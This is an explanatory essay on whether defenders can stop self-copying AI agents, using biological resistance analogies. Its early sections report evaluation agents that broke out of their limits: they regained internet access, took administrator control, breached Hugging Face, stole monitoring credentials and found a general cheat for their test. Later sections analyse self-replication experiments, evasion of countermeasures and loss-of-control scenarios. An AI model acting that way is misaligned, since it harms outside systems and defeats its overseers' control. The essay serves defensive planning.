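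If agents needed a day to get around each countermeasure and defenders always replaced a failed one in five and a half hours, a countermeasure would be working about 81 percent of the time. In July, the agents regained internet access 11 days and 17 hours before OpenAI began to stop the runs. If every replacement took that long and agents still needed a day, a countermeasure would be working only 8 percent of the time.

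OpenAI has since set much shorter targets for its response times. Monitors now examine the agents' reasoning and actions, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is now to pause, whereas on June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

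Together the two targets allow about an hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On that estimate, defenders would have had much more time than they needed. But nobody can rerun the incident to check, and agents that knew about the monitoring might have behaved differently. A one-hour response would also have been too slow to interrupt the 36-minute attack if the first alert had come only when agents began to build it.

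The next step is to stop agents without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. It is also developing tools to halt all runs of a given type, agent or task across the company. Such tools could cut response time to minutes for agents on OpenAI's own computers, but a company can't use them to stop agents running on other people's machines. The tools would also become targets, as the theft of the monitoring tool's credentials suggests, and OpenAI advises organizations to assume that agents will try to attack the controls.

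### How fast models can copy themselves

Air and colleagues ran their self-copying test at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each attempt, an agent had to break into a machine, transfer a model's files to it and start the model. Each copy took about 54 minutes. The researchers had deliberately built flaws into the target machines.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's leading models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. Neither company publishes its model files, so these models could not copy themselves and instead installed Qwen, a freely available model from Alibaba. The 81 percent rate therefore applies only to the first attack in a chain. Qwen would carry out the next attack, and a small version of Qwen copied itself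 in 33 percent of attempts.

Palisade also built a simulator for the worst case, in which vulnerable machines never run out and nobody defends them. In that simulation, one agent could become 13,000 within 12 hours. The number of agents would have to double every 53 minutes, which is almost exactly the time each copy took in the test. If only a third of attempts succeeded and failed ones took just as long, the doubling time would be a little over two hours.

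Anthropic's estimate is far slower because it concerns much weaker hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether small models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, and they expect a doubling time of days. Such a replicator could still do harm despite its slow growth, because there would be no central point at which to shut it off.

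The researchers tested parts of the process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another experiment, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) reports that setting up one working copy at that speed would take 71 to 150 hours. If each copy made one other in that time, the population would double every three to six days.

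Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a test in a simulated network of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. A program on one machine had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only freely available model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could carry out single steps but made mistakes when combining them.

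Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to Huxiu, the forecast extrapolates from a general index of model capability, on which small open models had been gaining about 13.7 points a year. A score on that index does not translate directly into a success rate for copying, so a small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still fail at copying.

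Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread and that the target machines required no login. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more favorable and called the work a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

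The critics are right that the test did not show a model breaking into anything. Anthropic had already described the result as an upper bound on real-world success because the machines had an open port. A Reuters report published by KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, also notes that the tests left out some security steps. The programs were told to spread, but that matters less for an estimate of speed, since someone could release a replicator with the same instructions.

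A greater weakness is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it, so a new copy could not have organized the next round by itself. The doubling time of days is an estimate for a replicator that nobody has yet built. Palisade's time per copy comes from a complete chain of copies, but on machines chosen to be easy to break into.

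### Why copying speed and redesign speed differ

Fast copying makes a population harder to shrink. If the population doubles every 54 minutes, defenders must remove more than half of all copies every hour to keep it from growing. They need to remove only 13 percent a day if it doubles every five days.

The two speeds also require very different response times. During the July 19 response, which took 5 hours and 34 minutes, a population that doubles every 54 minutes would grow about 75-fold, while one that doubles every five days would grow by 3 percent. But the slower population would grow about 1,800-fold in the 54 days between the first observations in May and the shutdown in July. Defenders facing a slow replicator can therefore take hours to shut it down, but they can't spend weeks deciding whether they have a problem.

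This growth does not help copies survive a countermeasure that works equally well against all of them. For that they need a redesign, which can be much faster or much slower than copying. OpenAI's agents found a general cheat in four hours without copying themselves. A population on TV boxes might copy itself every few days but take longer than that to work out why its copies were disappearing, since a thousand words of reasoning take roughly an hour at 0.39 tokens per second.

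Huxiu estimates that two million such boxes have only about as much combined computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. Divided into groups of 15, the boxes would still produce some 52,000 tokens per second in total. The groups could explore many ideas at once, but each line of thought would move at the speed of a single group. Thinking might therefore be the slowest part of a redesign for such a population, whereas it took OpenAI's agents minutes or hours. An agent that rented a faster model elsewhere would avoid this limit.

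Nolan reports that in Anthropic's experiments, when small models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The copies improved without any change to the model, much as OpenAI's agents did through their message board. Lo and Zhao call this kind of inherited learning Lamarckian. The notes helped with an installation task, not with evading a defender, so the result can't be used to estimate redesign time. But it suggests that agents can learn with each round of copying, in which case faster copying would also speed up redesign.

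Neither replication experiment included a defender who reacted, so only the OpenAI incident allows a comparison of the speed of redesign with the speed of response. OpenAI's defenders were clearly faster in only one respect. They closed the route to administrator control in hours, and the agents needed days to find another. Before that, however, the agents had held administrator control for nine days. The last row gives targets and an estimate by OpenAI, while the other rows come from the record of the incident.

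| Case | Time the agents took | Time the defenders took | Who was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator control of the package store, blocked on July 6 | About 6 days of evaluations to regain it | 5 hours 26 minutes from opening the incident to the rebuilt store | Defenders |
| Internet access, blocked on July 6 | At most about 24 hours of evaluations to regain it | 11 days 17 hours from then until shutdowns began | Agents |
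| General cheat for the test | Within 4 hours | About 11 days from the new message board until shutdowns began | Agents |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Under 13 hours from first running code to administrator-level access | About 8 days from the first command until OpenAI began shutdowns | Agents |
| Activity inside OpenAI on July 19 | 5 hours 31 minutes from the alert to solving a challenge | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert until shutdowns began | Agents, by 3 minutes |
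| Intrusion at Hugging Face, if OpenAI's new monitoring had been running | More than a day from the first page to the breach | About 1 hour to notify staff and pause the agents | Defenders, if OpenAI meets its targets |

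## Whether countermeasures can reach every copy

If 1 percent of 10,000 copies run where defenders can't reach them, those 100 survive whether defenders remove the other 9,900 in an hour or a month. Because nobody is removing the survivors, they can take as long as they need to redesign themselves.

Whether repeated sweeps can remove the surviving copies depends on why defenders missed them. Suppose the first sweep misses 1 percent of copies, leaving 100 running. If each sweep misses a random 1 percent, a second sweep straight after the first leaves about one copy, and a third almost certainly leaves none. But more sweeps won't help if the same 100 copies are out of reach every time.

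To bring the expected number of unreachable copies below one, coverage must exceed 1 − 1/N. That is 99.99 percent for 10,000 copies and 99.99999 percent for ten million. The larger population has to shrink only 75 percent faster than the smaller one, but the share of copies that countermeasures can't reach has to be a thousand times smaller.

Combining measures can raise coverage if they miss different copies. Four independent measures that each reach 90 percent of copies would together reach 99.99 percent. If all four miss the same home computers, they still reach only 90 percent.

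### What a refuge gives the survivors

In biology, a refuge is a place where part of a population escapes whatever is killing the rest, such as tissue that an antibiotic barely penetrates. Bacteria there survive without being resistant, so they are as vulnerable as ever to the same treatment once they leave. Defenders can likewise reuse a countermeasure against AI copies that it didn't reach the first time, until one of them finds a way around it.

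Many farmers who grow crops engineered to kill insects deliberately plant ordinary crops nearby as a refuge for insects without resistance. These insects mate with the few resistant ones from the main field, which helps keep resistance rare. AI agents copy themselves without mating, so a refuge would not dilute a successful variant in this way.

Unlimited time in a refuge gives the agents a limited advantage, because they must still leave to test a new variant against a countermeasure. A copy that goes dormant to avoid detection does no redesigning, while defenders keep patching software and changing their tools. The most dangerous refuge is one where copies can keep working and can obtain the defenses they will face.

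### The dispute over clearing loose agents

People who study AI agents operating outside human control disagree about how much a few surviving copies matter. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post written at CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes AI that can replicate and fully adapt in the wild as "beyond the point of no return". Suppose renting a graphics processor costs a dollar an hour. An agent that reliably earns more than that can pay for copies of itself, and each copy can do the same. If the model's files are already circulating on file-sharing networks, nobody can delete them all. Restarting cloud providers' machines could miss agents lying dormant on home computers, and a long internet shutdown would eventually starve cities. The agents would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

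The author expects the number of agents to level off, but estimates a 60 percent chance that full adaptation would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control. Early versions might be clumsy enough to be stopped. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives this possibility less weight and treats reliable replication as enough to make server shutdowns ineffective.

One reply to the post was that such agents would live at the margins of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find and remove them. They would have much less computing power than the leading AI companies, whose models would keep improving. Growth would also expose them, since spending millions of dollars on computing attracts the attention of suppliers and police, so even if stealing the money were easy, spending it on processors would be harder.

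Others answered that agents could survive without growing large. The agents could rent processors from sellers who ask few questions, or recruit people to buy gaming hardware in shops. If they split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate accounts and precautions, defenders could find one cell without learning where the others were. A cloud provider might also hesitate to cut off a customer who pays on time and breaks no law.

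The skeptics mainly argue that defenders could keep the agents few and weak, while their opponents argue that defenders could not find the last one. Both may be right, just as health authorities can keep a disease rare for decades without eradicating it. The upper bound depends on whether defenders can reach the last copy, so the skeptics' argument does little to support it. Their argument is more relevant to how much harm the agents could do. That depends on whether a small, hunted population could improve faster than the defenses around it, and there is no direct evidence on this yet.

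The history of computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, gives the skeptics some support. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) recounts that early worms could infect a double-digit percentage of the computers on the internet within hours. Worms became rarer as software grew harder to exploit, defenders patched it sooner and security teams learned to divert a worm's traffic. The internet also became less uniform, so a worm that relied on one flaw could infect fewer machines. Attackers also had less reason to release worms, because a valuable flaw was more useful for quiet espionage than for a noisy outbreak. But worms remained possible, and WannaCry and NotPetya later spread through a flaw in older versions of Windows.

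In the test by Air and colleagues, a freely available model copied itself across three continents, exploiting a different planted flaw at each step. Rohlf's judgment that autonomous AI replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term is now out of date, since it rested partly on models being unable to find and exploit flaws well enough. The variety of systems on the internet offers less protection against an agent that can switch methods, and defenders cannot stop such an agent by fixing a single flaw.

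Coverage also depends on who has the authority to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once a self-copying population is loose, no organization can enforce a shutdown everywhere the copies run. A company might decommission its own agents and still leave a "shadow population" on other people's machines. A defender's technical reach can therefore exceed its legal reach, and the smaller of the two limits its coverage.

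### Measures with global reach

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Vermeer (2025) cites it in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organization RAND, among the scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies. Vermeer considers what could be done about an AI that had spread this widely and threatened a catastrophe, but covers only technical measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

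The most drastic countermeasure is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At peak strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna, which could destroy small components. But each explosion would exceed three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, and a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

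Nobody can know, without setting off the pulses, what share of computers they would disable. They could cripple the power grid and leave copies in shielded buildings intact, which would hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to bring one about:

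- **Withdrawing routes.** If the largest network operators stopped announcing the routes to their networks, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all these operators at once, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up routes of its own.
- **Disabling the domain name system.** This system translates website names into numeric addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in allied countries. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could store the numeric addresses and carry on.
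- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** Cutting off the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. More than a thousand smaller exchange points would remain, along with satellites and private links.

Any effective internet shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of critical infrastructure. The agents would add fewer copies, but the shutdown would not remove existing ones. It might lengthen the redesign time, because isolated copies could not pool their discoveries as OpenAI's agents did. Defenders would then have to find the remaining copies without the internet.

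The remaining proposal is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves onto its machines and use up the computing power. Others would hunt for its copies and delete them. These hunters could use entire data centers, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. However, the hunters might lose if they are strictly limited, and giving them enough freedom to win might let them escape control too. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative.

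Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and focus on prevention. The study deliberately leaves out local measures and assumes an AI capable of threatening humanity, so it doesn't show that defenders would fail against weaker agents whose locations they knew. If defenders can find specific targets, Vermeer suggests cutting the power to a cluster of data centers or a region.

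Stopping a population from spreading is easier than eliminating it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats these as separate stages. Containment allows an AI to survive as long as it cannot operate freely. Defenders must then eliminate it before they lift the restrictions, or it could spread again. Dormant copies on scattered devices could make elimination very difficult, and the longer it takes, the more harm the restrictions do. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing beforehand, for instance by installing physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly, which would increase coverage before an emergency begins.

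### New copies that keep arriving

Reaching every existing copy is still not enough if new ones keep escaping. Cadotte models an authorized population whose members occasionally create unauthorized copies. If each unauthorized copy leaves b unauthorized successors on average, and each authorized agent creates c unauthorized copies per generation, then:

next unauthorized population = b × unauthorized population + c × authorized population

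When b is below 1, every unauthorized lineage eventually dies out. But the unauthorized population can still grow without limit if the authorized one keeps growing.

Suppose that 1,000 authorized agents increase by 10 percent per generation and that each creates an average of 0.01 unauthorized copies per generation. Defenders remove unauthorized copies fast enough that each leaves an average of 0.5 successors. A lineage founded by one escaped copy then has an expected size of about 0.001 after ten generations. But because authorized agents keep creating new copies, the expected number of unauthorized copies grows from zero at the start to 10 after one generation, 43 after ten and about 1,960 after fifty.

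If the number of escapes per generation is constant instead, the unauthorized population settles at that number divided by 1 − b. With ten escapes per generation and b = 0.5, the population settles at 20. Preventing every unauthorized copy from leaving successors would reduce it only to ten, because ten new copies would still escape each generation. Halving the number of escapes would also reduce it to ten, without removing copies any faster.

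Each escape also gives a redesign another chance to succeed. If one escaped lineage in a thousand found a way around the countermeasures, ten escapes per generation would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success within a hundred generations. Cadotte compares this with animal diseases that spread poorly among people but get another chance to adapt each time they cross over. Making escapes steadily rarer may not be enough. If the number per generation falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original level and so on, the unauthorized population shrinks toward zero, but the total number of escapes keeps growing without limit.

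### Measures that fail when alternated

Cadotte shows that switching between measures with different gaps to improve coverage can backfire, even when each measure would eliminate the population if left in place. The example has two abstract classes of agents, which could stand for copies on cloud servers and copies on home computers.

Under the first measure, each copy on a home computer leaves two successors on cloud servers, and each copy leaves only 0.1 successors by any other route. Under the second, each copy on a cloud server leaves two successors on home computers, and the other routes again yield only 0.1 each. Either measure, if kept in place, eventually reduces the population by about 45 percent per generation, because it moves copies to where they leave few successors. Switching measures too soon lets the copies multiply. The table follows 100 copies that all start on home computers,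 beginning with the first measure.

| Generation | First measure throughout | Switch every generation | Switch every two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | 61 | 422 | 61 |
| 3 | 52 | 846 | 88 |
| 4 | 22 | 1,697 | 29 |

Cadotte proves that in this example the population always dies out if each measure stays in place for at least two generations before a switch. The minimum would differ for other populations, and defenders would have to count it in copying cycles. If they switch measures daily, each one lasts more than 20 cycles against agents that copy themselves every hour, but less than one cycle against agents that need several days.

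Applying both measures at once would be better still if neither interfered with the other. A copy would have to get past both, so each route would yield only 0.1 successors. The 100 copies would fall to 20, then 4, then fewer than one. The danger in the example comes from lifting one measure when the other begins, which defenders with limited staff or impatient customers might feel they have to do.

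### Which populations the bound covers

The upper bound applies best to agents that can run only in a few large data centers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to such places as relatively straightforward technically. If a population runs in five data centers and each has an independent 99 percent chance of complying with a shutdown order, defenders have about a 95 percent chance of reaching every copy. Success then depends on speed, as the bound assumes.

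Even here, defenders have to know where all the copies are. OpenAI at first missed one version when it shut down its own models in July. The bound also covers only the copies that exist when the countermeasure begins. If the model's files are public, someone can start a new population the next day, and defenders face a continuing supply like the one in Cadotte's model.

The bound fails for agents spread over many poorly secured devices because part of the population never shrinks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* leaves open whether anyone could shut down such a system. With 10,000 infected devices and a 99.9 percent chance of cleaning each one, about ten copies would survive, and the chance of removing them all would be less than one in 20,000. Repeated sweeps would help little if they always missed the same machines, whose owners never install updates or answer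 warnings.

Defenders could still keep such a population small with regular sweeps. If ten survivors doubled every five days, roughly the pace that Anthropic's experiments suggest for household devices, they would need about 50 days to become 10,000 again. A monthly sweep would catch them at about 640. This could work as long as the survivors returned unchanged, as some criminal networks of hijacked computers have done after takedowns. If they came back as a variant that the sweep missed, defenders would need a new countermeasure.

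Some populations would combine the two arrangements, with copies running on household devices and renting a more capable model from a data center. Cutting off the rented model would leave the copies in place but force them to rely on whatever they could run themselves, which would be far slower. Defenders may therefore be able to lengthen the redesign time even if they can't reach every copy.

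## Whether gradual pressure helps a population adapt

Defenders who can't remove every copy at once might start with a mild countermeasure and gradually strengthen it. Critical-rate reasoning implies that this is risky, because a population may survive a slow change that would have wiped it out if sudden. Laboratory experiments with microbes mostly support this prediction. Doctors still disagree about whether they should therefore treat infections and tumors as aggressively as possible. Their reasons help show how far the prediction applies to agents that design their own variants.

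### Experiments with bacteria and yeast

In 1887, in one of the earliest known experiments on evolution, Dallinger had to raise the temperature slowly to keep single-celled organisms from dying out. *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, by Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, lists later experiments in which populations of viruses, bacteria, yeast and algae generally survived more often, or for longer, when conditions worsened slowly or only a little.

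In one of the clearest of these experiments, published in 2013, Lindsey and colleagues grew separate populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in tiny wells and exposed them to the antibiotic rifampicin. According to Bell, 801 populations received the full concentration suddenly, 270 received a moderately fast increase and 184 a gradual one. Very few survived the sudden treatment, most survived the gradual one, and survival under the moderate treatment was in between.

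A similar experiment with the antibiotic cefotaxime shows a smaller difference. In *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity*, researchers raised the concentration to four times the level that normally stops the bacteria from growing. Of the 25 populations that started at the inhibitory level, 17 survived. All 19 that started at lower concentrations survived. The steep increase in cefotaxime killed about a third of populations, whereas full-strength rifampicin killed nearly all.

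In *Range adaptation and eco-evolutionary rescue in a deteriorating environment*, Gonzalez and Bell (2011) exposed yeast to salt stress on plates of 60 populations each, with wells running from no salt at one end to high salt at the other. Salt levels stayed constant on some plates and rose slowly or quickly on others. The yeast either stayed in its own well, spread to neighboring wells or spread across the whole plate. With four plates for each of the nine combinations of salt change and spread, the experiment followed 2,160 populations. Each began with genetically identical yeast, so adaptation had to come from new mutations.

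The yeast adapted best when the salt rose slowly and some cells could move to nearby wells. Bell and Gonzalez then moved the populations abruptly to a salt level that would have killed their ancestors. Yeast that had already lived through rising salt was more likely to recover. According to McGill University's *Evolution to the rescue* (2011), this evolution took 50 to 100 generations.

Movement between wells let yeast adapt to moderate salt before meeting stronger salt next door. Bell reports that populations at the salty edge recovered about twice as often when cells could move, although only 5 percent of each population moved per growth cycle. Differences between places can therefore have the same effect as gradual change over time.

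Farmers face this problem when some plants receive a weaker dose of herbicide than others. In an experiment that Bell describes, Busi and Powles exposed ryegrass to doses of the herbicide glyphosate low enough for some plants to survive, then crossed the survivors. After three or four rounds, a third of the offspring could survive the full recommended field dose.

Earlier exposure does not always help. In another experiment by Gonzalez and Bell, eight growth cycles at survivable salt levels helped baker's yeast withstand a lethal level later, but did not help a closely related wild species. Earlier exposure can even be a handicap if the next stress is of a different kind. Algae that had adapted to one hostile environment were more likely to die out in a second, unrelated one than algae that had lived in favorable conditions. Yeast that had adapted to starvation also died out more often soon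 after exposure to a new stress, although the populations that survived this early phase were more likely to recover.

### Extra survivors and stepping stones

Slow change helps partly because it leaves more individuals alive for longer, which gives useful mutations more chances to appear. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, exposed hundreds of bacterial populations to different doses of streptomycin. All the treated populations shrank at first, and those that shrank least were the most likely to recover.

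Lindsey and colleagues found that extra survivors were only part of the explanation. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes how they examined bacteria that survived the gradual and moderate treatments. Many carried several mutations in genes that protect against the drug. The researchers used genetic engineering to test each mutation separately and found that some protected only against low concentrations.

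Such mutations spread while the dose is low, and their carriers can then acquire a further mutation that protects against a high dose. The first mutation alone would not save bacteria that meet the high dose immediately, so they need a single mutation that gives enough protection by itself. Bell adds that the researchers rebuilt the intermediate forms and found that high resistance could evolve only if the mutations came in a particular order.

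A rough calculation shows how much it can help a population to gain mutations one at a time. Suppose there are ten million cells and two mutations that each arise once in a million cells per generation. About ten cells gain the first mutation in each generation, but both mutations arise together in one cell only about once in 100,000 generations. Once the first mutation has spread to the whole population, about ten cells gain the second in each generation.

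Not every drug works this way. *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes* compares bacteria under several schedules of rising doses. The speed of the increase had more effect on whether the bacteria adapted than on how resistant they became. Most populations whose dose doubled at each step never reached the clinical threshold for resistance. Among populations that reached it under any schedule, the schedule made no significant difference to how resistant they were to two of the drugs, amikacin and piperacillin.

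Slow change can also hinder adaptation. Uecker and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Guzella and colleagues in which populations already contained some variants suited to high stress. When conditions deteriorated slowly, these variants disappeared before the stress became high enough to make them useful, so the populations adapted less well than under faster change.

Populations that survive strong pressure may also be harder to treat afterward. *Adaptation at different points along antibiotic concentration gradients* reports that resistance emerged more slowly at high antibiotic concentrations, but that the bacteria that evolved there grew at least as well across all concentrations as those from weaker treatments. At low doses, common mutations with small effects can take over before a rare, more powerful one appears. An abrupt measure might therefore succeed more often than a mild one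 but leave a tougher population when it fails. The evidence is mixed, though, as Uecker and colleagues cite another experiment in which gradual change left populations fitter than abrupt change did.

### The dispute over doses in medicine

The German physician Paul Ehrlich advised doctors to "hit hard" when treating infections, and Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, urged them to use enough of it. The rationale is that a large dose quickly reduces the number of microbes that could mutate and also kills those that are only partly resistant.

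In 2011, Read, Day and Huijben objected that some highly resistant microbes may already be present when treatment begins. Ordinary microbes hold them back by competing for the same resources. Aggressive treatment reduces this competition, and the more ordinary microbes it kills, the more the resistant ones can multiply. Biologists call this effect competitive release.

Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, combined the two effects in one formula. Let D be the risk from resistant microbes that arise during treatment, and S the risk from those already present:

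chance of resistance ≈ 1 − exp(−(D + S))

D is the number of resistant microbes that arise, each weighted by its chance of multiplying instead of dying out while still rare. If n resistant microbes are present at the start and each has a chance p of multiplying, S is −n ln(1 − p). A higher dose reduces the number of new resistant microbes but increases p, because fewer competitors remain. The figures in this table are invented to show how the balance can change:

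| | Lowest effective dose | Intermediate dose | Highest tolerable dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New resistant microbes expected | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that each one multiplies | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of resistance if none are present at the start | 18% | 33% | 10% |
| Chance of resistance if one is present at the start | 26% | 60% | 55% |

The highest dose is best if no microbes are resistant at the start, but the lowest dose is best if even one is. The intermediate dose is worst in both cases because it removes much of the competition while leaving many microbes alive to mutate.

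Day and Read conclude that the best dose is normally either the highest that patients can tolerate or the lowest that still works. They report that resistance peaks at doses in between, and call this pattern perhaps the most robust finding in the experimental literature. They argue that doctors tend to give more than the minimum for fear that treatment will fail, and less than the maximum for fear of toxicity, which can lead them to the doses that produce the most resistance.

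Whether the highest tolerable dose or the lowest effective dose works better depends largely on whether a tolerable dose can suppress the resistant strain. Day and Read ran 5,000 simulations of an infection at each dose. When the highest tolerable dose suppressed the resistant strain, it worked best. When they changed only that strain, making it more resistant to the drug, the lowest effective dose worked better. High doses then produced few resistant outbreaks, but those were very large. Low doses produced more outbreaks, but most were too small to cause illness.

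Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of failure. An earlier model by Ankomah and Levin supported high doses, but they counted resistance as soon as a single resistant microbe appeared. Day and Read counted it only when resistant microbes became numerous enough to cause symptoms or spread to someone else. In both models, high doses produce fewer resistant mutants, but only Day and Read's model includes what happens to the mutants afterward.

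Uecker and colleagues report that in a 2023 model by Czuppon and colleagues, the risk of resistance usually peaked around the lowest effective dose, so a dose below the peak would no longer work properly. If this holds for most drugs, the case for low doses is weaker than Day and Read suggest, although competitive release could still make a high dose fail.

Hitting hard can work against HIV. Patients who consistently take the recommended combination of drugs can stop the virus from multiplying altogether, so it has no opportunity to evolve resistance. Day and Read accept this as a success for Ehrlich's rule, but they object to using the rule where no tolerable dose can completely stop the pathogen from multiplying.

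### Containing a tumor or striking it twice

Some cancer researchers have stopped trying to eliminate tumors they expect to become resistant. In adaptive therapy, doctors reduce or pause treatment when a tumor shrinks and resume it when the tumor grows. They leave enough treatable cells alive to compete with the resistant ones, while keeping the tumor small enough for the patient to live with.

Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, calculated that containment can sometimes more than double the time before treatment fails, even if resistant cells grow as well as others without the drug. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from oncology*, report that adaptive therapy has slowed resistance in pilot studies, but stress that new strategies must succeed in large randomized trials before they can change clinical practice.

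In "first strike, second strike" therapy, doctors try to eliminate the tumor by shrinking it with one treatment and then switching to another before resistant cells can rebuild it. Rescue theory can help them time the switch, because it describes how a population falls to a low point before recovering. Uecker and colleagues list a 2025 model by Patil and colleagues among recent extensions of the theory to two consecutive changes.

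The timing of a second treatment can affect the chance of curing a tumor. Suppose a tumor has 10,000 cells, one of which resists the first treatment. Under that treatment, the resistant line doubles every day while the other cells halve in number. The tumor is smallest after about six and a half days, when roughly 100 ordinary and 100 resistant cells remain. If the second treatment misses one cell in a thousand at random, using it then gives about an 82 percent chance of killing every cell. If doctors wait until the fourteenth day, when the tumor has returned to 10,000 cells, they can expect ten cells to survive and have almost no chance of a cure.

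The best time to switch is therefore while the first treatment still looks like a success, with the tumor 98 percent smaller than at the start. A patient who could tolerate both treatments together would do even better, because the one resistant cell would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of also surviving the second treatment.

The same reasoning helps explain why vaccines have fared so much better than antibiotics. According to Bell, resistance to antibiotics is nearly universal, whereas resistance to vaccines is absent, and the main reason is probably the size of the pathogen population. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks pathogens while they are still very rare, but patients usually start antibiotics once they have symptoms, when the pathogens are already abundant.

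### Populations that design their variants

Extra survivors help agents that design their own adaptations at least as much as they help bacteria, because they add working time as well as chances for lucky accidents. In the earlier example, a redesign needs 10,000 copy-days of work. If a countermeasure halves a population of 10,000 every 12 hours, the copies can do only about 7,200 copy-days of work before they disappear. If defenders first spend one day on a milder version that only stops the population from growing, the agents gain another 10,000 copy-days and can finish the redesign.

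If the agents reason with a model that runs elsewhere, the number of survivors matters less, but time still helps them. Each day of mild pressure lets them study the countermeasure while losing few copies. This part of the warning against gradual pressure therefore applies to AI as well as to organisms.

Intermediate stages matter less for an AI agent that designs its own variants, because it can change many things at once. A bacterium that needs two mutations must usually survive with only one of them first. An agent can write a variant with new credentials, a new host and different network traffic without first running a copy that has only one of these changes.

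The earlier moving-optimum example shows how much difference this could make. After an abrupt jump of 6 trait units, organisms that closed 5 percent of their remaining gap each generation shrank to fewer than one in 100,000 of their original number. Agents that closed half the gap each cycle would lose about 84 percent of their copies over two cycles and then start to recover. Defenders would need a jump of about 14 units to reduce the agents as much as the 6-unit jump reduced the organisms. An abrupt measure still does more damage than a gradual one, but it has to be stronger against agents that are better at redesign.

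Agents that design their changes may still need intermediate steps if they don't know what defenses they face. For example, a defense might have four checks, with ten ways to try to get past each, only one of which works. If all four checks start together and the agents can't tell which one stopped a failed copy, they face 10,000 combinations and need about 5,000 attempts on average. If defenders introduce the checks one at a time, the agents can solve each before the next arrives, and need about 22 attempts in total. Gradual introduction helps the agents by confirming partial solutions, much as a low dose of antibiotic favors bacteria with the first of two resistance mutations. This advantage disappears if the agents can already tell which check stopped them.

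The medical argument against aggressive treatment is weaker for AI than for bacteria. It depends on ordinary microbes competing with resistant ones and holding them back, but an ordinary copy of an agent could install the resistant variant. Defenders who left ordinary copies running would be preserving copies that could become resistant later. Adaptive therapy would therefore be a poor model for defenders, unless the copies belonged to rival groups that fought over the same machines and kept their methods secret from one another.

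Resistance to a countermeasure could also do more harm than resistance to a cancer drug. Huijben and colleagues point out that resistance to a cancer drug evolves separately in each patient, so the drug generally remains useful for the next one. Pesticides and antimalarial drugs, however, become less effective for everyone as resistance spreads. A countermeasure against AI agents would probably resemble a pesticide, because agents could store a successful variant or pass it to another population.

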